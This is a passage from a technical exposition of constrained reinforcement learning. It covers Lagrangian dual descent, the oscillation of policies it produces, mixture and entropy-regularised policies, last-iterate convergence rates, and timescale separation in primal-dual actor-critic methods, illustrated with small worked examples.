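This inequality means that dual descent satisfies the condition of Neely's Theorem 2, with minus the main reward as the "penalty" to keep low. The theorem guarantees that the realised long-run average of $r_0$ is at least $(1-\alpha)P^\star + \alpha V_0(\pi^\dagger) - \eta m B^2/2$ with probability one. Because $\alpha$ can be as small as we like, this average is at least $P^\star - \eta m B^2/2$ on almost every run.

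Meeting the thresholds with probability one requires slightly more than the original assumptions. The epochs must be unbiased given the whole past, not just the current multipliers, because the proof relies on a law of large numbers for martingale differences, which are random errors whose expected value is zero whatever has happened before. If their variances don't grow too quickly, their average tends to zero with probability one, so the long-run average of the realised rewards matches that of the expected rewards.

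### Long-run averages and episode budgets

Sootla and colleagues, whose method gives the agent a safety budget for each episode, write that it is unclear whether dual descent with multipliers in the policy's input trains a policy that satisfies the constraint almost surely. They also consider the multipliers an unnecessary complication, since an agent can track its accumulated cost directly.

Part of the disagreement comes from how they restate the guarantee. Their summary requires an expected total to reach the threshold almost surely, but an expectation isn't random, so "almost surely" adds nothing. The theorem is about the realised average of a single infinite run.

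The same behaviour can satisfy a long-run average limit and still break a per-episode budget. Suppose the machine runs in episodes of 100 steps and may use 30 units of energy in each. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a multiplier that starts at zero, it uses 40 units in the first episode. If the multiplier carries over between episodes, the machine uses exactly 30 units in every later episode. Its long-run average is 0.3 per step, as the theorem guarantees, but it broke the budget in the first episode. If the multiplier is reset to zero at the start of each episode, the machine uses 40 units every time and violates both the budget and the long-run limit, because the accounting inequality holds only while the multiplier carries over. An agent with the kind of budget that Sootla and colleagues propose could stay within the limit in every episode by working for 30 steps and idling for 70.

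Their doubt is therefore justified for constraints on single episodes. One of their examples is landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be good enough, and a good landing tomorrow can't compensate for a crash today. But a fixed budget can't replace the multiplier when the limit is on a long-run average. A machine that uses 0.3 units per step forever uses infinitely many units in total, which no finite budget covers. A discounted budget would be finite, but it would limit a different quantity.

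The theorem covers a run during which the multipliers keep changing, but it does not guarantee that any single policy the agent follows along the way meets the thresholds.

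## Why can the final policy not simply be kept?

The machine that works or idles works 30 percent of the time only because the multiplier keeps switching its policy between working and idling. If an engineer stopped the multiplier updates at any point and deployed the current policy, the machine would either work all the time, using more than three times the energy allowed, or never work again.

### A monitoring problem with three regions

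Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the agent with two outer regions to show that this also happens in machines with more than one state. The middle region is $R_0$, and the outer regions are $R_1$ and $R_2$. The agent must move from $R_0$ to $R_1$ or $R_2$. It can stay in an outer region or return to $R_0$. As before, each outer region has a threshold of one third.

The main reward is 1 for each step in $R_0$, the first constraint reward is 1 for each step in $R_1$, and the second is 1 for each step in $R_2$. The thresholds don't affect which policy is best for given multipliers, so we can leave them out and count 1 for a step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for a step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for a step in $R_2$.

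The agent can't stay in $R_0$, so it can spend at most half its time there. Alternating between $R_0$ and $R_1$ earns $(1+\lambda_1)/2$ per step, while staying in $R_1$ earns $\lambda_1$. Alternating is better when $\lambda_1 < 1$ and staying is better when $\lambda_1 > 1$. The same holds for $R_2$, and the agent prefers the outer region with the higher multiplier:

| Higher multiplier | Best policy | Time in $R_0$ | Time in $R_1$ | Time in $R_2$ |
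|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$, below 1 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $\lambda_1$, above 1 | Stay in $R_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\lambda_2$, below 1 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_2$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $\lambda_2$, above 1 | Stay in $R_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under each of these policies, the agent ignores one outer region completely. Most ties don't help. If the multipliers are equal and below 1, the agent still spends half its time in $R_0$, leaving only half for the two outer regions, which together need two thirds. If one multiplier is 1 and the other is lower, the agent avoids the region with the lower multiplier. If they are equal and above 1, the agent settles in one outer region for good. Choosing that region by coin flip would meet both thresholds in expectation, but the agent would miss one of them on every run.

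The only remaining case is $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, where the dual function has its minimum. There every region gives the same weighted reward, so every policy is a maximiser. Some of these policies solve the problem, such as flipping a fair coin in every region to choose between the two available moves. The agent then spends a third of its time in each region, and no policy that meets both thresholds can spend more than a third in $R_0$. But staying in $R_1$ forever earns the same weighted reward, so maximising that reward does not favour the coin-flip policy.

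### Why the right multipliers don't give the right policy

When the duality gap is zero, an optimal policy $\pi^\star$ always maximises the weighted reward at the optimal multipliers $\lambda^\star$. The proof takes one line:

$$P^\star = d(\lambda^\star) \ge \mathcal{L}(\pi^\star,\lambda^\star) = P^\star + \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i^\star\big(V_i(\pi^\star)-c_i\big) \ge P^\star.$$

The first and last terms are the same, so both inequalities are equalities. The converse fails because other policies may also maximise the weighted reward at $\lambda^\star$ without meeting the thresholds.

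This situation is common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so for any multipliers some deterministic policy maximises the weighted reward. But a constrained problem often has only randomised solutions. In that case, at least two policies must maximise the weighted reward at the optimal multipliers $\lambda^\star$, a deterministic one that fails the constrained problem and a randomised one that solves it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that if there is only one maximiser at $\lambda^\star$, the difficulty disappears and the policies approach the optimum as the multipliers do.

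The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can expect the same result whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, so only the uniform strategy protects her if he changes his play.

In the monitoring problem, the multipliers correspond to Bob. At $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the Lagrangian is 1/3 both for staying in $R_1$ and for flipping fair coins. If $\lambda_2$ rises to 2, the Lagrangian for staying in $R_1$ falls to zero, because that policy never visits $R_2$. The Lagrangian for flipping fair coins is 1/3 whatever the multipliers are, because both surpluses are zero.

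According to the post, if a die decides what each visitor to a website sees, the result is hard to explain or account for. A deterministic policy would avoid this problem, but the best one can be much worse than the best randomised policy, as with the machine that an installer must set permanently. It can also be hard to find. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the thresholds is NP-hard, because a fast general method for doing so could also determine whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start.

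### How switching produces the right average

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran dual descent on the monitoring problem for 1,000 epochs of 10 steps, with $\eta = 0.5$. They plot the last 20 epochs, in which the probability of staying in $R_1$ is always either 0 or 1. It jumps from 0 to 1 at epoch 989, when $\lambda_1$ passes 1. The agent never spends exactly a third of an epoch in $R_1$, but its average over all epochs is one third. (An epoch of ten steps couldn't give exactly a third in any case. The probabilities of 0 and 1 are better evidence that no single epoch's policy solves the problem.)

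With these settings the updates are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the agent starts in $R_0$ with both multipliers at zero, breaks the first tie in favour of $R_1$, and alternates rather than stays when the higher multiplier is exactly 1. For the first 23 epochs it alternates between $R_0$ and one of the outer regions, changing to the other outer region after each epoch, while both multipliers climb towards 1. After one more epoch it enters a cycle that repeats every 24 epochs. Four consecutive epochs from the cycle show all four policies:

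| $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Policy | Steps in $R_0$ | Steps in $R_1$ | Steps in $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.97 | Go to $R_1$ and stay | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.82 | 1.08 | Go to $R_2$ and stay | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.93 | 0.85 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_2$ | 5 | 1 | 4 |

In every epoch of the cycle, the agent spends only one step in one of the outer regions, on its way out. Yet over the full 240-step cycle, it spends exactly 80 steps in each region.

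Averaging the multipliers doesn't produce a usable policy either. Both average 0.933 over the cycle, and the best policies for those values spend half their time in $R_0$, so they miss at least one threshold. A primal-dual method, which improves the policy gradually, switches in a similar way on this problem.

### Mixture policies

If no single policy from the run is good enough, the agent can keep all of them. A mixture policy draws one of the $K$ policies from the run at random, each with probability $1/K$, and follows it. Its expected long-run averages are the averages over the run,

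$$V_i(\bar\pi_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}V_i(\pi(\lambda_k)).$$

With unbiased epochs, taking expectations in the accounting inequality bounds the expected shortfall by $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_{i,K}-\lambda_{i,0}]/(\eta K)$. This bound shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, so in the limit the mixture meets the thresholds in expectation.

The agent in the monitoring problem uses each of the "stay" policies in 5 of the 24 epochs of its cycle and each of the "alternate" policies in 7. Suppose an agent instead picks one of these epochs at random and keeps its policy forever. It spends an expected 35 percent of its time in each outer region and 29 percent in $R_0$, so both thresholds hold in expectation. (These shares aren't exactly a third because the original run included steps spent moving from one policy's region to another's.) But every one of the policies neglects an outer region, so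 the agent violates a constraint on every run.

The agent can avoid this by drawing a policy again at regular intervals and following each one long enough that the steps spent switching hardly matter. It then has to store every policy. If each is a neural network with a million four-byte parameters, the policies from 1,000 epochs take up 4 gigabytes. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the memory and computation required as the reason practitioners deploy a single policy, even though most guarantees are for the mixture.

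Averaging the action probabilities in each region would save memory but give a different result. In the monitoring problem, the averaged policy leaves each outer region with probability 19/24 per step and chooses between them with equal probability. It spends only 28 percent of its time in each, so it misses both thresholds. Drawing whole policies reproduces the long-run averages of the run. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that drawing actions from the average policy does so too, but this example shows that it does not when the action probabilities are averaged.

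The correct way to merge the policies is to average their occupancy measures. Here this gives an agent that leaves each outer region with probability 7/17 and has the same long-run averages as the mixture on almost every run. This averaging requires the long-run frequency of every state-action pair under every policy, which is easy to compute with three regions but impractical when the policies are neural networks in a large environment.

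In principle, a few policies are enough. González Hernández and Villarreal (2009) prove in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* that, under mild conditions, a problem with $m$ constraints has an optimal policy that combines at most $m+1$ deterministic ones. The monitoring problem needs only two. The agent can stay in $R_1$ for a third of the time and alternate between $R_0$ and $R_2$ for the rest, as long as it rarely switches between these two policies.

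For unichain processes with $K$ constraints, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most $K$ states. This bound fails for the monitoring problem, which isn't unichain. The problem has two constraints, but any stationary policy that spends a third of its time in each region on almost every run must randomise in all three regions. The same paper shows that for a single constraint, a round-robin schedule with no randomness is also optimal. The machine's repeating pattern of three steps of work and seven of idling is a simple case.

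### Making the best policy unique

To get a single policy from the multipliers, we can change the problem so that each set of multipliers has only one maximiser. The usual way is entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness by adding $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy's choice to the reward at each step, for some small $\tau > 0$. If a policy chooses action $a$ with probability $p_a$, the entropy is $-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$, which is zero if one action is certain and largest if all actions are equally likely.

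Suppose the machine works with probability $p$. With entropy, its Lagrangian is

$$0.3\lambda + (1-\lambda)p - \tau\big[p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

Without the last term this is a straight line in $p$, so the best choice is always 0 or 1 unless the line is flat. The entropy term bends the line downwards and gives it a single peak. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$p_\tau(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}.$$

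With $\tau = 0.1$, the machine works 73 percent of the time at $\lambda = 0.9$, 50 percent at $\lambda = 1$ and 27 percent at $\lambda = 1.1$. Substituting $p_\tau(\lambda)$ into the Lagrangian gives the new dual function,

$$d_\tau(\lambda) = 0.3\lambda + \tau\ln\big(1+e^{(1-\lambda)/\tau}\big), \qquad d_\tau'(\lambda) = 0.3 - p_\tau(\lambda).$$

The kink at $\lambda = 1$ has become a smooth bend, and the slope is the surplus of the unique maximiser. The minimum is where the slope is zero, at

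$$\lambda_\tau = 1 + \tau\ln(7/3),$$

or about 1.085 for $\tau = 0.1$. There the machine works exactly 30 percent of the time. If each update uses the exact surplus and the step size is small enough, the multiplier settles at this value. The engineer can then stop the updates and keep the policy.

In the monitoring problem, all policies earn the same weighted reward at $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, so the multipliers alone can't determine which one the agent follows. With entropy as the tiebreaker, the agent picks the most random policy, which flips a fair coin in each region and solves the problem exactly. With other thresholds, the multipliers would have to move away from 1.

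Smoothing the policy with an entropy reward biases it when the best policy is deterministic. With no energy limit and $\tau = 0.5$, for example, the machine would work only 88 percent of the time. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this bias but makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier. If the multiplier is 0.01 below its best value, the share of time the machine works rises from 30 to 32 percent with $\tau = 0.1$, but to 54 percent with $\tau = 0.01$. The updates must therefore take smaller steps when $\tau$ is small. At $\eta = 0.1$, the machine's multiplier settles with $\tau = 0.1$ but keeps oscillating with $\tau = 0.01$.

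### Algorithms that return a single policy

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* builds a complete algorithm from this idea and bounds how long it takes. The method guarantees its last iterate, the single policy it holds when it stops. The setting is discounted. Each update has three steps:

1. Starting from the previous policy, take $K$ policy steps towards the maximiser of the weighted reward with entropy. Each step shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated value.
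2. Compute the new policy's surplus on each constraint.
3. Multiply the multipliers by $1-\eta\mu$, for a small $\mu > 0$, and subtract $\eta$ times the surpluses. If a multiplier leaves a set range, move it back to the nearest end.

After the last update, the algorithm holds the multipliers fixed, takes some further policy steps and returns the result.

The factor $1-\eta\mu$ pulls the multipliers slightly towards zero. This regularisation speeds up convergence but leaves a small violation. At the machine's fixed point, the pull balances the violation, so the machine works with probability $0.3+\mu\lambda$. With $\mu = 0.01$ that is about 31 percent, just over the limit. The theorems allow violations of this size because they guarantee only that the reward and each constraint value are within order $\varepsilon$ of their targets, with $\tau$ and $\mu$ proportional to $\varepsilon$.

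The cost depends on how many policy steps the algorithm takes before each update of the multipliers. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Policy steps per update | Total policy steps | Increase for ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, close to full maximisation | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ | 100 times |
| 1, from any start | $1/\varepsilon^{5}$ | 100,000 times |
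| 1, from a good start | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | about 3,200 times |
| 2, from a good start | $1/\varepsilon^{2.75}$ | about 560 times |

A good start is a first policy very close to the maximiser for the first multipliers. Finding one takes only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ extra steps. After that, the multipliers move slowly enough that one policy step per update keeps the policy close to the changing maximiser.

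The results assume the Slater condition. The range for the multipliers depends on the Slater margin, so the user has to know a lower bound for it. The main theorems also assume exact values for every policy. Estimation errors limit the accuracy the algorithm can reach.

These rates look better next to the earlier results the paper lists. In 2022, Ying and colleagues reached $1/\varepsilon^2$ with nearly full maximisation, but they needed a more complicated update and assumed that the process could start in any state. In 2023, Ding and colleagues proved a rate of $1/\varepsilon^6$ for a primal-dual method with one constraint, under the same assumption about the start. Müller and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2024 and allowed several constraints, but their bound was $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ and covered only episodes of fixed length. Lu and colleagues get a last-iterate guarantee by using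 the augmented Lagrangian method, a classical technique in constrained optimisation, instead of entropy.

An agent that must also explore an unknown environment needs more data. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts episodes of experience instead of policy steps. For processes with finitely many states, it improves the bound from $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ to $1/\varepsilon^{6}$. By this bound, ten times the accuracy still takes a million times as many episodes.

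All these last-iterate guarantees are for discounted returns or fixed-length episodes. They can't be extended to long-run averages just by letting $\gamma$ approach 1, because the bounds behind them can grow without limit. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, for example, the bound on how quickly the slope of the dual function can change is $m/(\tau(1-\gamma)^3)$, which goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

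A fixed policy also lacks the multiplier's feedback. Suppose the machine works with probability 0.3 in each step, independently of the past. Its average cost tends to 0.3 with probability one, but its total cost typically differs from the allowance by about 14 units after 1,000 steps and about 460 after a million. With the multiplier running at $\eta = 0.1$, the total cost never exceeds the allowance by more than 10.6 units. The fixed policy also can't adjust if working starts to use more energy.

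### Violations on the way to the final policy

A good final policy doesn't undo the violations that occurred during training. Dual descent on the monitoring problem has bounded soft violation, because neither multiplier goes much above 1. But in every second epoch its policy neglects $R_1$, which adds $1/3$ to the hard violation of that constraint. After 1,000 epochs, the total is about 167 for $R_1$ and about the same for $R_2$.

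Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, combines their shrinking safety margin with entropy and the same pull on the multipliers to control both hard violation and the last policy. For the machine with $\mu = 0.01$, lowering the energy limit from 0.3 to 0.28 would reduce the share of work from 31 to about 29 percent, which is within the real limit. The margin must cover both this bias and the learning errors, so it must shrink no faster than they do.

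In FlexDOME, the margin shrinks like $t^{-1/6}$ after $t$ episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. This is slow enough to cover the errors and the bias, but a tenfold reduction in the margin takes a million times as many episodes. The bound on lost reward per episode falls at the same rate. With suitable fixed settings, the last policy is within order $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and satisfies every constraint after about $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, up to a logarithmic factor.

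In tests on random processes with 20 states, FlexDOME kept violations near zero while two other primal-dual methods oscillated. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by $10^{-5}$ in these tests because it was too conservative. The tests therefore support the design but provide little evidence about the margin the theorem requires. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* presents an algorithm that allows a hard violation that grows like $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes and in return limits the total loss of reward to the same order.

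If the agent starts with a policy that it knows to be safe, it can meet the constraints from the first episode. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, build on an algorithm that mixes this safe policy with a more promising one. Suppose an episode may cost at most 30 in expectation, the safe policy costs at most 10, and the new policy could cost as much as 50 given the data so far. The agent then follows the safe policy with probability

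$$\frac{50-30}{50-10} = 0.5,$$

so its expected cost is at most $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30$. As it collects data, the upper estimate for a good policy falls and the agent can use that policy more often.

If the safe policy barely satisfies the constraints, the agent must follow it most of the time and so makes slow progress. Zuo and Stradi therefore use the early episodes to look for a policy that satisfies the constraints by a larger margin, without breaking them along the way. Even if the main reward changes arbitrarily between episodes, the total loss over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the known margin of the first policy and $\rho$ is the largest margin of any policy. They prove that no safe algorithm can achieve a better order.

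With high probability, the constraint holds in every episode, but only for the expected cost. In the example, the agent chooses one of the policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. It follows the new policy in half of the episodes, and the expected cost of those episodes may be as high as 50.

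## What changes when the policy is learned while the multipliers move?

So far, the agent has had a maximising policy ready for every value of the multipliers. An agent that is still learning has no such policy. A primal-dual method takes one gradient step on the policy between multiplier updates instead. If the numbers $\theta$ determine the policy $\pi_\theta$, as the weights of a neural network do, the two updates are

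$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta_\theta\, \widehat\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\pi_{\theta_k}, \lambda_k), \qquad \lambda_{i,k+1} = \big[\lambda_{i,k} - \eta_\lambda\, g_{i,k}\big]_+,$$

where $\widehat\nabla_\theta$ is a gradient estimated from samples.

The accounting inequality still holds, because it holds for any way of choosing actions. The proof that $\lambda_{i,K}/K$ tends to zero no longer applies, because it relies on the current policy earning at least as much weighted reward as the Slater policy, and a partly trained policy may earn less. Most convergence proofs for learned policies therefore use differential equations instead.

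### Noisy updates and the equation they follow

Stochastic approximation, which Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951, studies updates of the form

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta_k\big(F(x_k) + M_{k+1}\big),$$

where $F(x_k)$ is the average direction of the update and $M_{k+1}$ is noise. Suppose the noise is independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of 1. With $\eta = 0.01$, 100 steps move $x$ by about $F(x)$, and the noise adds an error of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$. With $\eta = 0.0001$, 10,000 steps produce the same movement and an error of only 0.01. If a step of size $\eta$ counts as an amount $\eta$ of time, the path of $x$ approaches a solution of $dx/dt = F(x)$ as the steps shrink.

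For the multipliers, the equation is

$$\frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} = \begin{cases} c_i - V_i(\pi(\lambda)) & \text{if } \lambda_i > 0 \text{ or } V_i(\pi(\lambda)) < c_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second line is the cut-off at zero. For the machine that works or idles, $\lambda$ rises at a speed of 0.7 below 1 and falls at a speed of 0.3 above 1, so it reaches 1 and stays there. The two speeds cancel only if the machine works 30 percent of the time. What was a repeating pattern of work and idling is now a multiplier at rest. (Because the speed jumps at 1, this is strictly a differential inclusion, which allows any mixture of the two speeds there.)

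With a maximising policy, solutions always approach the minimum of the dual function. Like the multiplier updates, they move against a subgradient, but they move continuously and so cannot overshoot.

### What the standard assumptions rule out

Noisy updates follow their equation only under certain conditions. The convergence proof in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) checks a typical list. It first requires that $F$ change smoothly enough for the equation to have a unique solution. The other conditions are easier to understand through what goes wrong without them:

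- The step sizes must add up to infinity. If the machine's step sizes added up to only 1, its multiplier could never climb from 0 past 0.7, and the machine would work forever.
- The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum. The total variance of the accumulated noise is then finite, so the noise still to come shrinks to zero. With constant steps the multipliers never stop jittering. Steps of $k^{-a}$ satisfy both conditions if $\tfrac12 < a \le 1$.
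- The noise must have mean zero given the past. If a faulty sensor reported 0.05 units too little energy per step, the machine would settle at an average of 0.35, above its limit. Successive samples from one run usually break this condition, because a robot at its charger now will probably be there in the next step too. A weaker condition, controlled Markov noise, allows such dependence if the process forgets its past quickly compared with the speed at which the policy and multipliers change.
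- The iterates must stay bounded. A policy that computes its action probabilities from exponentials of its parameters can become deterministic only if those parameters go to infinity. Algorithms usually prevent this by moving any value that leaves a set range back to the range's edge.
- The equation must have a stable set of limit points. Otherwise its solutions might never settle, even without noise.

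Primal-dual methods can easily break the last condition. Let the machine's policy be simply the probability $p$ of working, kept between 0 and 1. Its Lagrangian is $0.3\lambda + (1-\lambda)p$, so with equal step sizes the two updates follow

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 1 - \lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = p - 0.3.$$

Solutions that start near $p = 0.3$, $\lambda = 1$ circle this point at a constant distance. Too much work raises the multiplier, and a multiplier above 1 reduces work until the machine works too little. The multiplier then falls, and the machine works more. $p$ never settles, but its average over a full circle is 0.3.

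The general theorem doesn't exclude this. As *PPO-EAL* (2026) explains for a method of training robot controllers, the theorem guarantees only that the iterates converge to an invariant set of the equation, a set that solutions never leave. A circle is such a set. The proof needs a further argument to show that the set contains only points that satisfy the constraints.

For the machine, the entropy reward with $\tau = 0.1$ keeps pulling $p$ towards the best value for the current $\lambda$, and nearby solutions spiral in to $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda \approx 1.085$.

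### Three speeds

The classical approach lets the policy change much faster than the multipliers. It grew out of actor-critic methods, which learn a policy (the actor) together with a critic that estimates how much reward to expect from each state. The policy update uses these estimates to judge actions. With constraints, the multipliers are a third quantity to learn.

Let the step sizes be $\alpha_k$ for the critic, $\beta_k$ for the policy and $\eta_k$ for the multipliers. Timescale separation means that $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ and $\eta_k/\beta_k$ both tend to zero. For example, $\alpha_k = k^{-0.6}$, $\beta_k = k^{-0.8}$ and $\eta_k = k^{-1}$ satisfy this condition. After a million steps, the critic's step size is about 16 times the policy's, which is about 16 times the multipliers'. After a billion steps, both factors are about 63.

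Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, write the proof out in full. They limit the variance of the rewards instead of a long-run average, but the argument has the same three steps:

1. While the critic learns, the policy and multipliers hardly move. With both fixed, the critic converges to its estimates for that policy.
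2. While the policy learns, the critic has already converged and the multipliers still hardly move. A multiplier step is $\beta_k$ times a bounded quantity times $\eta_k/\beta_k$, and since this ratio tends to zero, the multipliers follow $d\lambda/dt = 0$ on the policy's clock. The policy climbs the Lagrangian until it reaches a point $\theta(\lambda)$ where the gradient is zero.
3. While the multipliers move, the policy is always close to $\theta(\lambda)$. For constraints on long-run averages, the multipliers therefore follow $d\lambda_i/dt = c_i - V_i(\pi_{\theta(\lambda)})$, with the cut-off at zero.

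The third step seems to leave out something. When a multiplier changes, the policy changes too, and this might also affect the Lagrangian. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda_i}\, \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_{\theta(\lambda)}, \lambda\big) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta(\lambda)}{\partial \lambda_i} + V_i(\pi_{\theta(\lambda)}) - c_i,$$

and the first term vanishes because the gradient is zero at $\theta(\lambda)$. This is the envelope theorem from mathematical economics. It means that the surplus is still the right slope, even though the policy is only a stationary point and not a maximiser.

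*An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) used this theorem to analyse the first constrained actor-critic method for long-run averages. Its convergence proof covers problems small enough for a table with one entry per state. *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan, 2012) replaced the table with an approximation and proved convergence with probability one to a locally optimal solution. In a test, the algorithm routed jobs through a network of queues with limits on the average queue lengths and converged to a point that met the limits. Recent proofs, such as the one in *Actor-Critic Learning for Risk-Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2025), still use the same order of speeds.

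### When the policy has nowhere to settle

The proofs of these theorems assume that $\theta(\lambda)$ is a well-behaved function of the multipliers. That assumption fails in the monitoring problem, because the best policy jumps when a multiplier passes 1. The theorems therefore don't contradict that example, in which the agent keeps switching between policies and none of them solves the constrained problem.

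Slowing the multiplier down makes the multiplier converge, but not the policy. Suppose the machine's $p$ follows $1-\lambda$ as before, but the multiplier moves 100 times more slowly than the policy. If the machine starts with $p = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, it first works all the time, then overshoots to $p = 0$, and afterwards $p$ swings between 0 and 0.6 forever. The multiplier swings only between 0.97 and 1.03. If the multiplier is 10,000 times slower, its range narrows to between 0.997 and 1.003, but $p$ still swings between 0 and 0.6.

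Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' own primal-dual run has the same problem. They trained an agent on the monitoring problem for 400,000 epochs of ten steps each, with a step size of 0.0025 for the multipliers and 0.025 for the policy. The multiplier for $R_1$ passed 1 near epoch 382,000. A maximising agent would have switched to staying in $R_1$ immediately, but this one switched only near epoch 390,000.

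During such a lag, the agent still follows a policy that suits the old multipliers, so the shortfall keeps growing. Each epoch without a visit to $R_1$ adds a third of an epoch to the shortfall. Over 8,000 epochs, it could grow by about 2,700 epochs, and the multiplier could rise by as much as 6.7. The long-run average can still recover, because this shortfall is at most 0.7 percentage points when spread over 390,000 epochs, but the delay matters much more to a user who needs $R_1$ watched now.

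The policy reacts late partly because the gradient is weakest when the policy ought to change. The slope of the machine's Lagrangian in $p$ is $1-\lambda$, which is zero when $\lambda$ passes 1 and small for some time afterwards. With the two step sizes from the monitoring run, a machine that is working all the time when $\lambda$ passes 1 takes about 200 steps to bring $p$ down to 0.3. By then $\lambda$ has reached 1.22, and the machine has used about 89 units more than its allowance since the crossing. A machine that maximised the Lagrangian at every step would go over by at most 0.7 units. The learning machine's overuse is $0.7/\sqrt{\eta_\lambda\eta_\theta}$, so quadrupling the policy step size halves it.

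### Local optima

Gradient steps can also leave the policy stuck at a point, whatever the multiplier's value. Suppose a robot makes two turns per round and can't tell the first from the second, so it turns left with the same probability $p$ both times. The constraint reward is 1 for two left turns, 2 for two right turns and 0 otherwise, which averages $p^2 + 2(1-p)^2$ per round. There is no other reward, and the threshold is 1.5 per round.

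Always turning right exceeds the threshold by 0.5, so the Slater condition holds. But if $p$ starts above $2/3$, the gradient leads to $p = 1$, where the robot always turns left. A larger multiplier makes the slope steeper but doesn't change its direction. The robot then falls short of the threshold by 0.5 in every round while the multiplier grows without bound. A method that finds only local optima can therefore violate an attainable constraint forever.

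The proof in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) assumes that every local minimum satisfies the constraint, an assumption that fails in the robot's task. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses the Slater condition and a zero duality gap to show that its multiplier converges to the optimal value. That step works only if the policy is a global maximiser for each multiplier, but the proof's first step finds only a stationary point. Ganesh, Mondal and colleagues (2025) prove global convergence for long-run averages with a primal-dual natural actor-critic method, which rescales the policy gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities.

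### From limits to numbers of samples

The early theorems establish where an algorithm converges but not how fast. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that proofs based on differential equations do not give a convergence rate.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) gave the first finite-time convergence rate for three-timescale methods with a linear critic and long-run averages. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ samples to reduce the squared norm of the Lagrangian's gradient to $\varepsilon$. An earlier analysis of unconstrained actor-critic methods has the same exponent, so adding multipliers doesn't worsen the rate.

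A later variant updates the policy fastest, the critic second and the multipliers slowest. This reverses the usual order of policy and critic, so the method resembles value iteration, which always acts on its latest estimates and gradually improves them, rather than policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it. Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, prove that a constrained version needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many samples, compared with about 316 times as many at a rate of $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$.

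A small policy gradient is weak evidence that a policy satisfies its constraints. At $\lambda = 1$ the machine's Lagrangian does not depend on $p$, so its policy gradient is zero even if the machine works all the time and uses more than three times its energy limit.

### Multipliers that move faster than the policy

Common software moves the multiplier faster than the policy, the reverse of what these proofs assume. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, looked up the default step sizes in three widely used implementations. One uses 0.05 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy, a ratio of 167. The other two use 0.035 and 0.0003, a ratio of 117. Baelde treats these ratios as upper bounds on how much faster the multiplier moves. Implementations use a fast multiplier because a slow one leaves constraints violated for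 a long time.

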